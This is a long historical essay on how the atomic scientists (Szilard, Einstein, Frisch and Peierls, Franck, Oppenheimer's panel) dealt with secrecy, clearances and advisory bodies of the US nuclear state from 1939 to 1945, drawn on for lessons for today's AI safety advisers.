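# What the atomic scientists' dealings with the nuclear security state teach AI safety advisers

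## The atomic scientists, the nuclear state and the question for AI advisers

The atomic scientists were the physicists, chemists and engineers who worked out how to build nuclear weapons during the Second World War and then spent decades trying to influence what governments did with them. Some wrote to presidents or sat on secret committees. Others lobbied Congress, designed bigger bombs or safer ones, quit, or met privately with colleagues from the other side of the Cold War. Most of this happened in the United States, though Soviet physicists faced similar choices under a much harsher government.

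AI researchers have begun to read this history, and some of them now advise defense and intelligence officials. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, recommends reading it as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map.

### How the weapons work

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus splits and releases two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei. If two of those neutrons each split another nucleus, the number of fissions doubles at every step. After eighty doublings, which take about a millionth of a second in a bomb, the number reaches about 10²⁴, roughly the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium.

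The reaction dies out in a small lump because too many neutrons escape through the surface. The smallest amount that keeps it going is the critical mass. A bomb has to keep its material below that threshold until the chosen moment and then push it past the threshold quickly, before the heat blows everything apart. The Hiroshima bomb did this by firing one piece of uranium at another down a gun barrel. A gun was too slow for plutonium, which contains an impurity that starts the reaction early, so the Nagasaki bomb used explosives to squeeze a plutonium sphere from all sides. The Union of Concerned Scientists explains in *How Do Nuclear Weapons Work?* that this works because critical mass falls as density rises.

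In a hydrogen bomb, X-rays from a fission explosion compress and heat a second stage containing light elements until their nuclei fuse, which releases far more energy. Physicists discussed a fusion bomb, which they called the Super, as early as 1942, but Edward Teller and Stanisław Ulam found a workable design only in 1951. Designers can keep adding fuel, so the weapon's force has no obvious upper limit. A bomb the United States tested in 1954 exploded with more than a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and three times what its designers had predicted.

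The chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in Germany in December 1938 and published almost at once. According to Ord, three physicists in different places saw within about a week of the news that a chain reaction might follow. It was much less clear how much uranium a bomb would need. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, in Paris, put the critical mass at 44 tons, which would have made a bomb impractical. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, redid the calculation for nearly pure uranium-235 and fast neutrons, and got "a pound or two". Their estimate was too low (the Hiroshima bomb held 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but it made a bomb look achievable through a very expensive industrial effort. The American program overlooked fast neutrons for two years, until the British pointed them out.

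When governments had to decide whether to try to build an atomic bomb, the answer depended on calculations that few people could do and fewer could check. Ministers and generals could not judge the physics themselves, so they had to decide how far to trust the physicists. This gave a handful of scientists, several of them recent immigrants with no political standing, a hearing they would not otherwise have had.

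### The institutions

In the United States the scientists dealt first with a small, slow government committee on uranium, set up in October 1939. They then dealt with civilian research agencies under the engineer Vannevar Bush and, from June 1942, with the Army. The Army's program, the Manhattan Project, spent most of the $1.83 billion that the bomb cost up to August 1945. Under General Leslie Groves it employed about 125,000 people at its peak, nearly one American in a thousand. Most of them built or ran the plants that produced uranium-235 and plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did the design work with about 4 percent of the money. Few people, even at the top of the government, knew the project's purpose before Hiroshima.

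Scientists had little formal say over policy during the war. In October 1941 President Roosevelt reserved policy questions for a small group of senior officials, and Bush then told the physicists not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because much of the best thinking about the weapon's consequences came from the scientists who were shut out.

The U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up the peacetime system, replacing the Army with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), five civilians whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed. The AEC owned all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it. It could build weapons only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year. A General Advisory Committee (GAC) of nine civilians, who met at least four times a year and were paid $50 a day, was to advise the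 AEC on "scientific and technical matters". That phrase did not explicitly cover whether a weapon ought to exist, and the members caused trouble when they gave their view on that question in 1949. The armed services had a separate liaison committee, which could take objections through the service secretaries to the president.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which lasted from 1946 to 1977, had eighteen members drawn from both chambers of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), which examines whether the committee could be a model for overseeing intelligence agencies, describes it as one of the most powerful committees in congressional history. It handled every bill on nuclear matters, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". It also saw secret nuclear data that no other committee could see. Its members and the circumstances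 made it more powerful than Congress had intended.

The weapons came from three laboratories that the government owned and contractors ran. Los Alamos continued after the war. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a competitor, after Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence had lobbied for a second laboratory. Sandia, in Albuquerque, engineered most of the non-nuclear parts, including fuzes and, later, locks. The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore, so a weapons physicist was usually a university employee working on a federal contract with a federal clearance.

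The White House had authority over all of them. The 1946 Act settled who could make weapons and who could hand them to the military, but it formalized nothing about their use, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on The President and the Bomb, a reference site on nuclear command. Presidents kept that decision for themselves. From 1957 they also had their own scientific advisers, the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC).

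### Clearance and Restricted Data

Physicists, not generals, brought secrecy into nuclear research. From February 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, urged colleagues in America, Britain and France to withhold their fission results to avoid helping Germany. The French team published anyway. But by June 1940, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the American rules, a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit was reading fission papers before publication. The committee withheld the sensitive ones on the promise that journals would later print them with their original dates.

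It is hard to say how much withholding papers helped. One withheld paper showed that graphite worked well in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. But Soviet physicists published correct figures for graphite in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. The silence also alerted Soviet physicists, who saw that the American papers had stopped appearing and concluded that a bomb project was under way.

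Scientists also introduced compartmentalization, the rule that each person learns only what their own task requires. When Bush's agency began recruiting professors for military research in 1940, many officers doubted that academics could keep quiet, and the agency adopted the rule. Its secretary later thought the rule had been stricter than necessary but had probably made the services more willing to share their secrets. This was an early form of a bargain that recurs throughout this history, in which scientists accepted limits on what they could know and say in return for access.

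Groves enforced compartmentalization more zealously. He testified in 1954 that if he had shown the leading scientists the whole project, "they would never do their own job". Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that without compartmentalization, the United States would have had a bomb before the invasion of Europe. Nobody can test that claim, and Szilard had fought Groves for years, but the project did ignore a useful Navy method of enriching uranium until 1944.

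The 1946 Act made wartime secrecy permanent through a new legal category, Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists ("born classified"), whereas other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Officials decide only whether to release Restricted Data. The rule applies no matter who had the idea, so a professor with no government contract who produces Restricted Data at a blackboard has no right to show it to a colleague. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

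A security clearance is permission to see such material. Under the Act, the FBI investigated a person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the AEC then decided whether giving them access would endanger "the common defense and security". The current U.S. Code still lists those three grounds, under *The Public Health and Welfare*. The test is a prediction about a person, so the government can refuse or withdraw a clearance without proving wrongdoing, and old friendships can count as evidence. Disclosing the material with intent to injure the United States could bring life imprisonment or death.

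Together the two rules let the state decide who could advise it, though either alone would have left scientists more room. A physicist without a clearance could argue about nuclear policy but lacked the stockpile figures and design details that many of the arguments depended on, and any official could reply that the physicist would think differently if he knew the facts. A physicist with a clearance knew the facts but could not use them in public. The government decided who received a clearance and could take it away. Appealing to Congress did not solve the problem, because members outside the Joint Committee could not see the data either. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay by historians in Issues in Science and Technology, goes further and calls the classification system a cudgel against critics, while granting that some nuclear secrets deserved protection.

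### What the scientists tried

Within this system scientists took roughly seven courses of action, and the same person often tried several.

- They warned the state, as Szilard did in 1939 when he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb.
- They advised in confidence, as Oppenheimer did on a wartime panel and then as chairman of the GAC.
- They went public, as the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch did by helping to found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.
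- They armed the state faster, as Teller did in pressing for the hydrogen bomb and, thirty years later, for missile defense.
- They advised from a protected distance, as Richard Garwin did on PSAC and in JASON, a group of mostly academic consultants to defense agencies, while IBM paid his salary.
- They made the weapons safer, as Harold Agnew of Los Alamos did when he argued for permissive action links, coded locks that block unauthorized use.
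- They refused the work and talked across borders, as Joseph Rotblat did when he left Los Alamos and later helped to run Pugwash, a series of private conferences between scientists of both blocs.

The main events fall within about fifty years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1939 | Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt |
| June 1942 | The Army takes over the bomb project |
| July–August 1945 | Szilard and 69 others petition President Truman over the use of the bomb; the United States destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
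| August 1946 | The Atomic Energy Act becomes law |
| August 1949–January 1950 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb; the GAC advises against a crash program for the Super; Truman orders work on it to go ahead |
| November 1952 | The United States tests its first full-scale hydrogen device |
| June 1954 | The AEC withdraws Oppenheimer's clearance |
| 1957 | Pugwash holds its first conference; President Eisenhower creates PSAC |
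| June 1962 | President Kennedy orders coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe |
| 1972–1973 | The United States and the Soviet Union limit anti-ballistic missiles by treaty; President Nixon abolishes PSAC |
| March 1983 | President Reagan announces the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars" |
| 1987 | An American Physical Society panel finds that beam weapons for SDI need at least another decade of research; Mikhail Gorbachev stops making a treaty on missiles in Europe depend on limits to SDI |

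### The question

Access here means a standing opportunity to advise the officials who make decisions, usually with secret information in return. The question is what the atomic scientists gained from access and what they gave up for it.

The first part is about counterfactual influence, the difference between what governments decided and what they would have decided without the scientists. This is hard to establish, because an adviser who recommends what a president already wants will look influential in the minutes, while one who loses the vote may have changed the terms of the next decision or changed nothing. Good judgment also doesn't guarantee good results. Ord thinks highly of the scientists' foresight, yet he describes them as having some notable successes by 1945 "but not obviously creating good effects overall".

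The drawbacks are easier to see, though no easier to add up. Cleared advisers gave up the right to tell the public what they knew. They lent their names to decisions that some of them opposed, and the government could take away their standing if it disliked their advice. The public was also worse off, because the people best able to check official claims had often promised to keep what they knew secret.

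Some of the AI researchers who face this choice today work in government testing centers, such as the since-renamed US AI Safety Institute, where they examine new models for dangerous abilities. Others work for AI companies and adapt models for defense or intelligence agencies under classified contracts. Academics and nonprofit staff brief officials from outside, with or without a clearance. Ord cautioned in 2022 that the comparison with the bomb is loose, because the bomb came out of a world war and rival national programs, whereas companies may lead the development of AI. The role of companies is probably the largest difference for advisers. In 1946, government-owned facilities held nearly all American knowledge of nuclear weapons. Private companies now hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, so officials who want expert advice must often get it from people whose employers sell AI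 products.

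## Warning the government: the Einstein–Szilard letter

Szilard's first reason for telling the state was that Germany might build a bomb. Fission was a German discovery, and physicists in Berlin could make the same calculations as physicists in New York. Szilard, who had left Berlin two months after Hitler took power, expected Hitler to use any weapon he could get. Nobody knew in 1939 whether a bomb was feasible. Finding out would take tons of uranium and graphite, more than a university physics department could afford. Professors also couldn't find out what the German army was doing or keep the Belgian Congo's uranium away from it. A government could do these things if someone persuaded it to.

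Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had arrived from Italy about three weeks before the news of fission and thought a chain reaction unlikely. In a passage that Spencer Weart quotes in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would work and taking precautions. Szilard's rule is better when a false alarm does little harm, as in 1939, when a government that listened to him and found nothing would have wasted some graphite.

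### The patent and the secrecy campaign

Szilard had been trying to interest a government since 1934. In 1933, in London, he had thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, though he didn't know whether any element would sustain one. He patented the idea anyway, under a British law that let inventors assign weapons patents to the Crown and keep them secret.

The historian Alex Wellerstein suggests in Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that Szilard wanted the filing to put his idea in front of military reviewers who might pay for experiments. They didn't, which Wellerstein finds understandable because the patent depended on a nuclear process that nobody had observed, and many of its details were wrong. In December 1938 Szilard gave up and wrote to the Admiralty that the idea would not work and did not need to be kept secret. Weeks later, after hearing about fission,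 he retracted this by telegram, according to his biographer in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014).

Grace was working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI wanted to know whether Szilard had really foreseen a dangerous technology years ahead and done something useful about it. Her study came out in 2015, and MIRI's *New report* summarizes her findings. She credits Szilard with several important correct predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and that it could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. But the patent neither hid the technology nor brought it to the military's attention, and it is unclear which of these Szilard intended.

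Once fission had been discovered, Szilard needed other physicists' cooperation to keep the research secret. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on fission, and warned him that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs. He promised to cable if physicists in New York agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his fission experiments and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

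Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay the papers.

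At the end of March, Szilard and a colleague cabled a full plan to Paris. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, so nobody would lose credit for being first, but the editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists backed the plan, and a rival group in Washington agreed to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute to comply.

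Joliot refused in the first week of April. He believed in open science, and he expected power reactors long before bombs. He needed to publish first to get money for reactors. An American press release had also led him to think, wrongly, that the main result was already out. And the plan seemed to come from two Central European refugees loosely attached to Columbia, so he doubted that everyone would keep to it. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

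Szilard had tried to stop Joliot's group from publishing, but on 22 April it published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number is enough for a chain reaction. Weart traces official research in Britain and Germany to this paper, which prompted physicists in both countries to write to their governments. Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April and says a war office project began immediately afterwards. The paper therefore helped start the German program that Szilard warned Roosevelt about that summer.

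He had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on how a reactor might work, and he proposed paying young physicists who gave up publications. In May he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissionable element. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the same process that June. The protests that followed helped Breit's committee get its screening of papers accepted. The government had done nothing, although an admiral at an April meeting on uranium had suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

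Wellerstein told Grace that this campaign was probably Szilard's most important contribution, because the screening system gradually grew into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Grace finds that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but adds that this may not have mattered much, since the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

### The letter and the committee

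Fermi had gone to Washington to describe chain reactions to the Navy, which showed no interest. In the summer of 1939 Szilard went to see Albert Einstein, an old friend from Berlin, who was staying on Long Island. Einstein had not thought of a chain reaction. They first planned to warn the Belgian royal family, whom Einstein knew, about the uranium in the Congo. Then they decided to write to President Roosevelt.

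The letter of 2 August is more modest than its reputation suggests. The full text is in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium was almost certain to come soon, and that a bomb was conceivable "though much less certain". A bomb carried into a port by boat might destroy the port, but it could well be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep in touch with the physicists, look for uranium ore and raise money from private donors. He did not ask for a project to build a bomb. His evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines, and that a senior official's son was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments.

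Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist who knew Roosevelt, agreed to deliver the letter. Then Germany invaded Poland, and Sachs did not see the president until 11 October. According to the Department of Energy's *Einstein's Letter*, Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about funding. Sachs persuaded him over breakfast the next morning.

Roosevelt handed the matter to Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, who chaired a new Uranium Committee that included one Army and one Navy officer. Szilard, Teller and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, attended the first meeting on 21 October. According to Lanouette, an Army man asked whether they meant something like the death ray the Army hoped to test on a goat. When someone asked how much money they wanted, Teller said $6,000.

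Five days later, Szilard described a larger experiment in a memorandum to Briggs, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*. It called for a pile of about 100 metric tons of graphite with 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide embedded in it. He admitted that he could not predict whether it would work. The committee recommended buying four tons of graphite, with uranium to follow if the first experiments went well. The $6,000 reached Columbia in February 1940 (Department of Energy, *Committee on Uranium*), and the bomb eventually cost about 300,000 times as much.

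The émigrés soon lost much of the access they had gained. When Bush's new research agency absorbed the committee in June 1940, it barred foreign-born scientists from serving on it, in deference to the Army and Navy. That August an Army intelligence officer advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work. The New York Review of Books quotes his report, in which he called Fermi "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard "very pro-German". Both men nevertheless kept working on chain reactions at Columbia.

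### How the project became large

Most popular histories start the Manhattan Project with the letter. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, argues that without it the United States would probably have built the bomb at about the same time. Roosevelt had already heard about fission, a Navy laboratory was looking into it, and another agency would probably have set up a committee like the one the letter prompted. The actual committee's work did not lead directly to a bomb program. By early 1941 it had failed to convince the officials who ran American war research that a bomb was worth attempting.

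An outside review that May did not convince them either. Its members expected that by 1943 radioactive material could be dropped on an enemy, and that a reactor could power ships in three or four years. F. G. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (1999), an official history, reports that Bush saw no evidence in the review that uranium would be useful if war came soon. Bush's deputy, James Conant, had argued for shelving the work until after the war.

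The British changed American officials' minds. Mark Oliphant, the Australian physicist who ran Frisch and Peierls's department in Birmingham, had taken their estimate of a small critical mass to British officials, who set up a group of physicists under the code name MAUD. In 1941 the MAUD Committee reported that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant that produced enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and the first material could be ready by the end of 1943. By Ord's figures, the American version of the committee's recommended separation process cost roughly 25 times as much. But the report described a bomb that would fit in a plane and might be ready before the war ended, whereas Einstein had described one that might need a ship to carry it.

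Briggs received the British papers and locked them in his safe. Oliphant flew to the United States in August 1941 to ask why nobody had replied, and learned that Briggs had not shown them to his own committee. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mark Oliphant*, he then saw Fermi, Conant and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory. At one meeting he told the Americans that they had no right to work on power plants. He said the bomb would cost $25 million and that Britain had neither the money nor the manpower to build it.

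This story probably gives Oliphant slightly too much credit. Bush, the man who mattered most, had already received a draft of the MAUD report in July through his agency's London office, as the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* notes, so Briggs had not kept it from him by locking it in a safe. Oliphant did win over Lawrence, who then lobbied for the bomb himself. It is hard to separate the report's effect from that of Oliphant's visit.

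On 9 October 1941 Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt. The president told him to move as fast as possible but not to start production without further approval, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. An American panel confirmed the main British conclusions in November. Roosevelt returned Bush's report with a handwritten "OK" in January 1942, after the country had entered the war, and approved the full production effort that December. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the first three years after the letter and $1.8 billion in the next three.

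The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History disagrees with Wellerstein and calls the letter "vital" because it led to the committee, which came before the larger project. But that order of events doesn't show that the committee caused the project, and the committee's chairman held back the British report. Grace also found no sign that the committee caused the later acceleration. Wellerstein calls his own counterfactual speculative and allows that the committee may have kept some scientists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work, which seems about the most one can claim for the letter.

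Frisch and Peierls, who were also refugee physicists afraid of a German bomb, warned a government too, and their warning did lead to the Manhattan Project. Unlike Szilard in 1939, they had a critical mass to report. Their argument also reached Roosevelt through Bush, who could see the president in person and had the authority to act on the answer.

The letter became famous partly because officials wanted it to be. Wellerstein notes that the government inserted the letter into many early copies of its 1945 report on the project. Einstein was a well-known pacifist, so if even he had thought the bomb necessary, few people would argue.

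### The race with Germany

Cameron Reed (2025) writes in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of a recent history, that German scientists came "nowhere close" to a nuclear weapon. Reed blames poor coordination, low priority and limited resources, among other things. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, German leaders had judged a bomb a poor prospect by the end of 1942, and they never built up an industrial program. The American program began to expand rapidly that year.

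This raises an awkward objection to what the scientists did. Mark Walker writes at the start of *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), the book Reed was reviewing, that it is difficult to imagine the United States investing so heavily without credible reports of German work. If he is right, the false alarm had a serious consequence. Fear of a rival who had dropped out brought nuclear weapons into the world earlier than they would otherwise have come, perhaps by years, since a peacetime Congress would have been much harder to persuade.

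The usual reply is that the fear was reasonable given the evidence at the time, and for the early years this holds up well. Germany did have a military uranium project when Einstein signed the letter. From the spring of 1940, much of a leading Berlin institute was working on uranium. The MAUD Committee knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, and it warned that its own line of work would occur to "any capable physicist". The scientists were also frightened for personal reasons, since Szilard, Einstein, Frisch and Peierls were all émigrés of Jewish descent (Wellerstein 2015, *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*).

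The reply is weaker for the period after 1942. Szilard had wanted a government involved partly because only a government could find out what the Germans were doing, but Gosling writes that the American government had little reliable intelligence on the German effort until late in the war. The Alsos mission, a team sent by Groves, eventually established that the German program had foundered by mid-1942 and never left the laboratory. The government should have found this out much sooner, because billions of dollars and the whole strategic rationale depended on it.

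But an earlier answer might not have stopped the work. The MAUD Committee had argued in 1941 that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended first, because no country would want to be without such a weapon. Officials therefore had a reason to finish the bomb that did not depend on Germany. Most of the scientists stayed, though Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos. Szilard petitioned against using the bomb on Japan without first offering surrender terms.

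The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes Einstein as later saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have never lifted a finger". He could not have known this in August 1939, when the German project was a few months old and nobody on either side knew how much uranium a bomb would need.

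## Inside advice and dissent over the use of the bomb in 1945

By 1944 the scientists were less afraid of a German bomb, and some had begun to worry about an arms race with the Soviet Union. Niels Bohr had escaped from occupied Denmark the year before and was advising the British and American projects. He thought the two governments should talk to the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it, because early talks would make it easier to agree on international control.

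In *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, the physicist Nina Byers (2002) describes Bohr's attempt to win support for international control of the bomb. Roosevelt, whom Bohr reached through the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter, was sympathetic but wanted to know what Churchill thought. Churchill angrily rejected the idea when Bohr saw him in London. In September 1944 the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and signed a memorandum in which they refused to tell the world about the bomb "with a view to an international agreement regarding its control and use". They added that when a bomb was ready they might, "after mature consideration", use it against the Japanese.

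Einstein heard about this and suggested that he and Bohr go around the governments and tell leading scientists they knew in other countries. Bohr refused because he thought they should follow the wartime security rules. He would have lost his access if he had broken them.

Two other insiders, Vannevar Bush and his deputy James Conant, made a similar argument on 30 September 1944. They warned Secretary of War Henry Stimson that secrecy would give the United States only limited protection, and that preventing an arms race would require international inspection. In the annotated document collection *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, Burr (2005) notes that two historians trace the memorandum to worry about Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly. Stimson had therefore known the argument for more than eight months when scientists in Chicago warned him in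 June 1945 that the monopoly would not last.

### The Interim Committee and its scientific panel

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. His successor, Harry Truman, learned the full scope of the project from Stimson and General Groves on 25 April. Groves wrote in his report for the meeting that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

Stimson then set up a committee to advise on the bomb and on what should follow the war. He called it the Interim Committee because Congress did not yet know about it. Stimson chaired it, and the members included Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton, Under Secretary of the Navy Ralph Bard, and James Byrnes, a former senator whom Truman was about to make secretary of state. Four scientists served as its advisory panel: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Karl's brother Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Metallurgical Laboratory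 ("Met Lab") in Chicago.

It is unclear how much anyone wanted the scientists' advice on using the bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Groves as saying that the committee existed "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show the public that the War Department had not decided alone. Groves had an interest in spreading the responsibility, but Arthur Compton also remembered the bomb's use as "a foregone conclusion" when the panel met the committee on 31 May.

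The agenda that day included hydrogen bombs, secrecy and what the notes call the problem of "undesirable scientists". General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, suggested inviting Soviet scientists to the first test. The group instead concluded that the United States should try to stay ahead in nuclear weapons in case relations worsened. According to *The Manhattan Project*, over lunch those present discussed a harmless demonstration of the bomb and rejected it, partly because an announced bomb might fail to go off. The committee preferred to aim at a war plant "closely surrounded by workers' houses". On 1 June, it adopted Byrnes's proposal to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

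Accounts differ on what the panel was asked. Its members wrote that Stimson had asked them "to comment on the initial use of the new weapon". Compton recalled a narrower request, to say whether they could devise a demonstration likely to end the war without hitting a live target. In either case, nobody asked the panel whether Japan might surrender without the bomb, or on what terms. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state, was telling Truman that same week that the war would last longer unless the United States promised to keep the emperor. The panel did not mention this in its answer, and its members had not seen the relevant intercepted Japanese messages.

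### The Franck Report

By then the Met Lab had finished most of its war work, so its staff had time to think about what came next. James Franck, who had led its chemistry division, was a German physicist with a Nobel Prize. He had worked on gas masks for the German army in the First World War and resigned his chair in 1933 in protest at the Nazi race laws. According to *James Franck* (2010), by his grandson, the physicist Frank von Hippel, he had joined the project on the condition that, if the United States got the bomb first, he could present his views on its use to someone at the highest level of government.

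Compton briefed the laboratory about the Interim Committee on 2 June. Byers thinks he did not mention that the committee favored immediate use. Compton then appointed several panels on the future of atomic energy, and Franck chaired the one on political questions. Its seven members included Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of the panel's report. They finished it on 11 June.

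*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) began by arguing that secrecy would not keep the bomb from the Soviet Union for long. The basic facts of fission were common knowledge, and Soviet physicists had understood them in 1940, so they could repeat the American work "within a few years" whatever the United States concealed. After the war, the project's own scientists would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems. Cornering the world's uranium would not help either, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was bound to have some.

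Franck's group thought that staying ahead by building more bombs would give the United States little protection, because no other kind of war favored the attacker so heavily. They estimated that within ten years a bomb holding 20 kilograms of nuclear explosive, of which 6 percent fissioned, would equal 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles of a city. With ten tons of the explosive, an enemy could hope to wipe out the industry and most of the people in 500 square miles or more. Americans were unusually exposed because they lived and worked in a few dense areas. A country that feared being outnumbered might also be tempted to strike first. The only defense the group could see, short of a treaty, was to break up the big cities and spread people and factories across the country.

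Franck and his colleagues saw international control as the remaining option. They reasoned that every government, including the Soviet Union's, would dread nuclear war, so only a lack of trust stood in the way of an agreement. How the United States first revealed the bomb therefore mattered a great deal. If it destroyed a Japanese city without warning, other nations would hardly believe its proposal to abolish such weapons. The group pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them, and that polls showed the public would disapprove of using gas even if it shortened the war.

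The Franck Report proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, the wartime alliance against Germany and Japan. America could then say, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." The report didn't rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the allies and the American public approved, and perhaps after an ultimatum. To control nuclear weapons internationally, it suggested rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound mined. It said either method would need real inspection, since no country could stake its existence on other countries' signatures.

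For readers who thought control was hopeless, they argued that if an arms race was coming anyway, the United States should want to delay it, because it expected to have a large stockpile in five or six years. In that case even a demonstration might be a mistake. This half of the argument is weaker, because a project that large was unlikely to stay hidden for years after the war, and the group had just explained why secrecy would fail. They admitted that leaks might start the race anyway, and that Congress might not pay for a weapon the public had never seen.

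The Franck Report's technical forecast held up well. It estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. The report's claim about trust is much harder to defend. Von Hippel quotes the historian David Holloway, who thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans did.

Franck and Compton took the report to Washington on 12 June, found Stimson out of town and left it for him. Compton added a covering letter objecting that the report gave too little weight to the lives that a quicker end to the war would save. He also doubted that anything short of "a military demonstration", by which he meant an attack on a city, would persuade the world to make the sacrifices that lasting security required.

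When Rabinowitch asked to publish the report in 1946, the Army made him cut several passages. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) recovered a sentence that censors had typed over and inked out. As far as he can read it, the group feared that unannounced use might lead other nations "to regard us as a nascent Germany".

### The panel's answer

The scientific panel replied on 16 June in two pages, which Oppenheimer signed for all four members. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel first advised telling Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it, and inviting their suggestions for cooperation. It then reported that scientists disagreed about how the bomb should first be used. Those who wanted a harmless demonstration hoped to outlaw the bomb. Others wanted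 to save American lives by using it at once, and believed this would also improve international prospects. The panel leaned towards immediate use. It could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", and it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

The four men ended by saying that scientists had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" of atomic power. This was an odd disclaimer, because they had just made a judgment about what would make Japan's leaders surrender. Franck's group had opened with much the same disclaimer, but then said that the few people who knew of the danger had a duty to speak because the public knew nothing of it.

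The two documents also deal with different questions. Franck wanted to show the bomb to the allies to make a postwar agreement possible. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) points out that the panel was concentrating on ending the war and so changed the intended audience to the Japanese government. Franck already thought Japan was nearly beaten, and never claimed that a demonstration would make it surrender.

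The panel had a good case on its own question. Von Hippel and Yoshida work out that the fireball from a night explosion over Tokyo Bay would have peaked after about a second and a half and faded to a tenth of its brightness by eight seconds. Few officials would have happened to be watching, and the blast would have left no lasting evidence. A forest near Tokyo would have been a better target, because the felled and burned trees would have covered an area three kilometers across. They think this might possibly have affected the government as much as the destruction of two distant cities.

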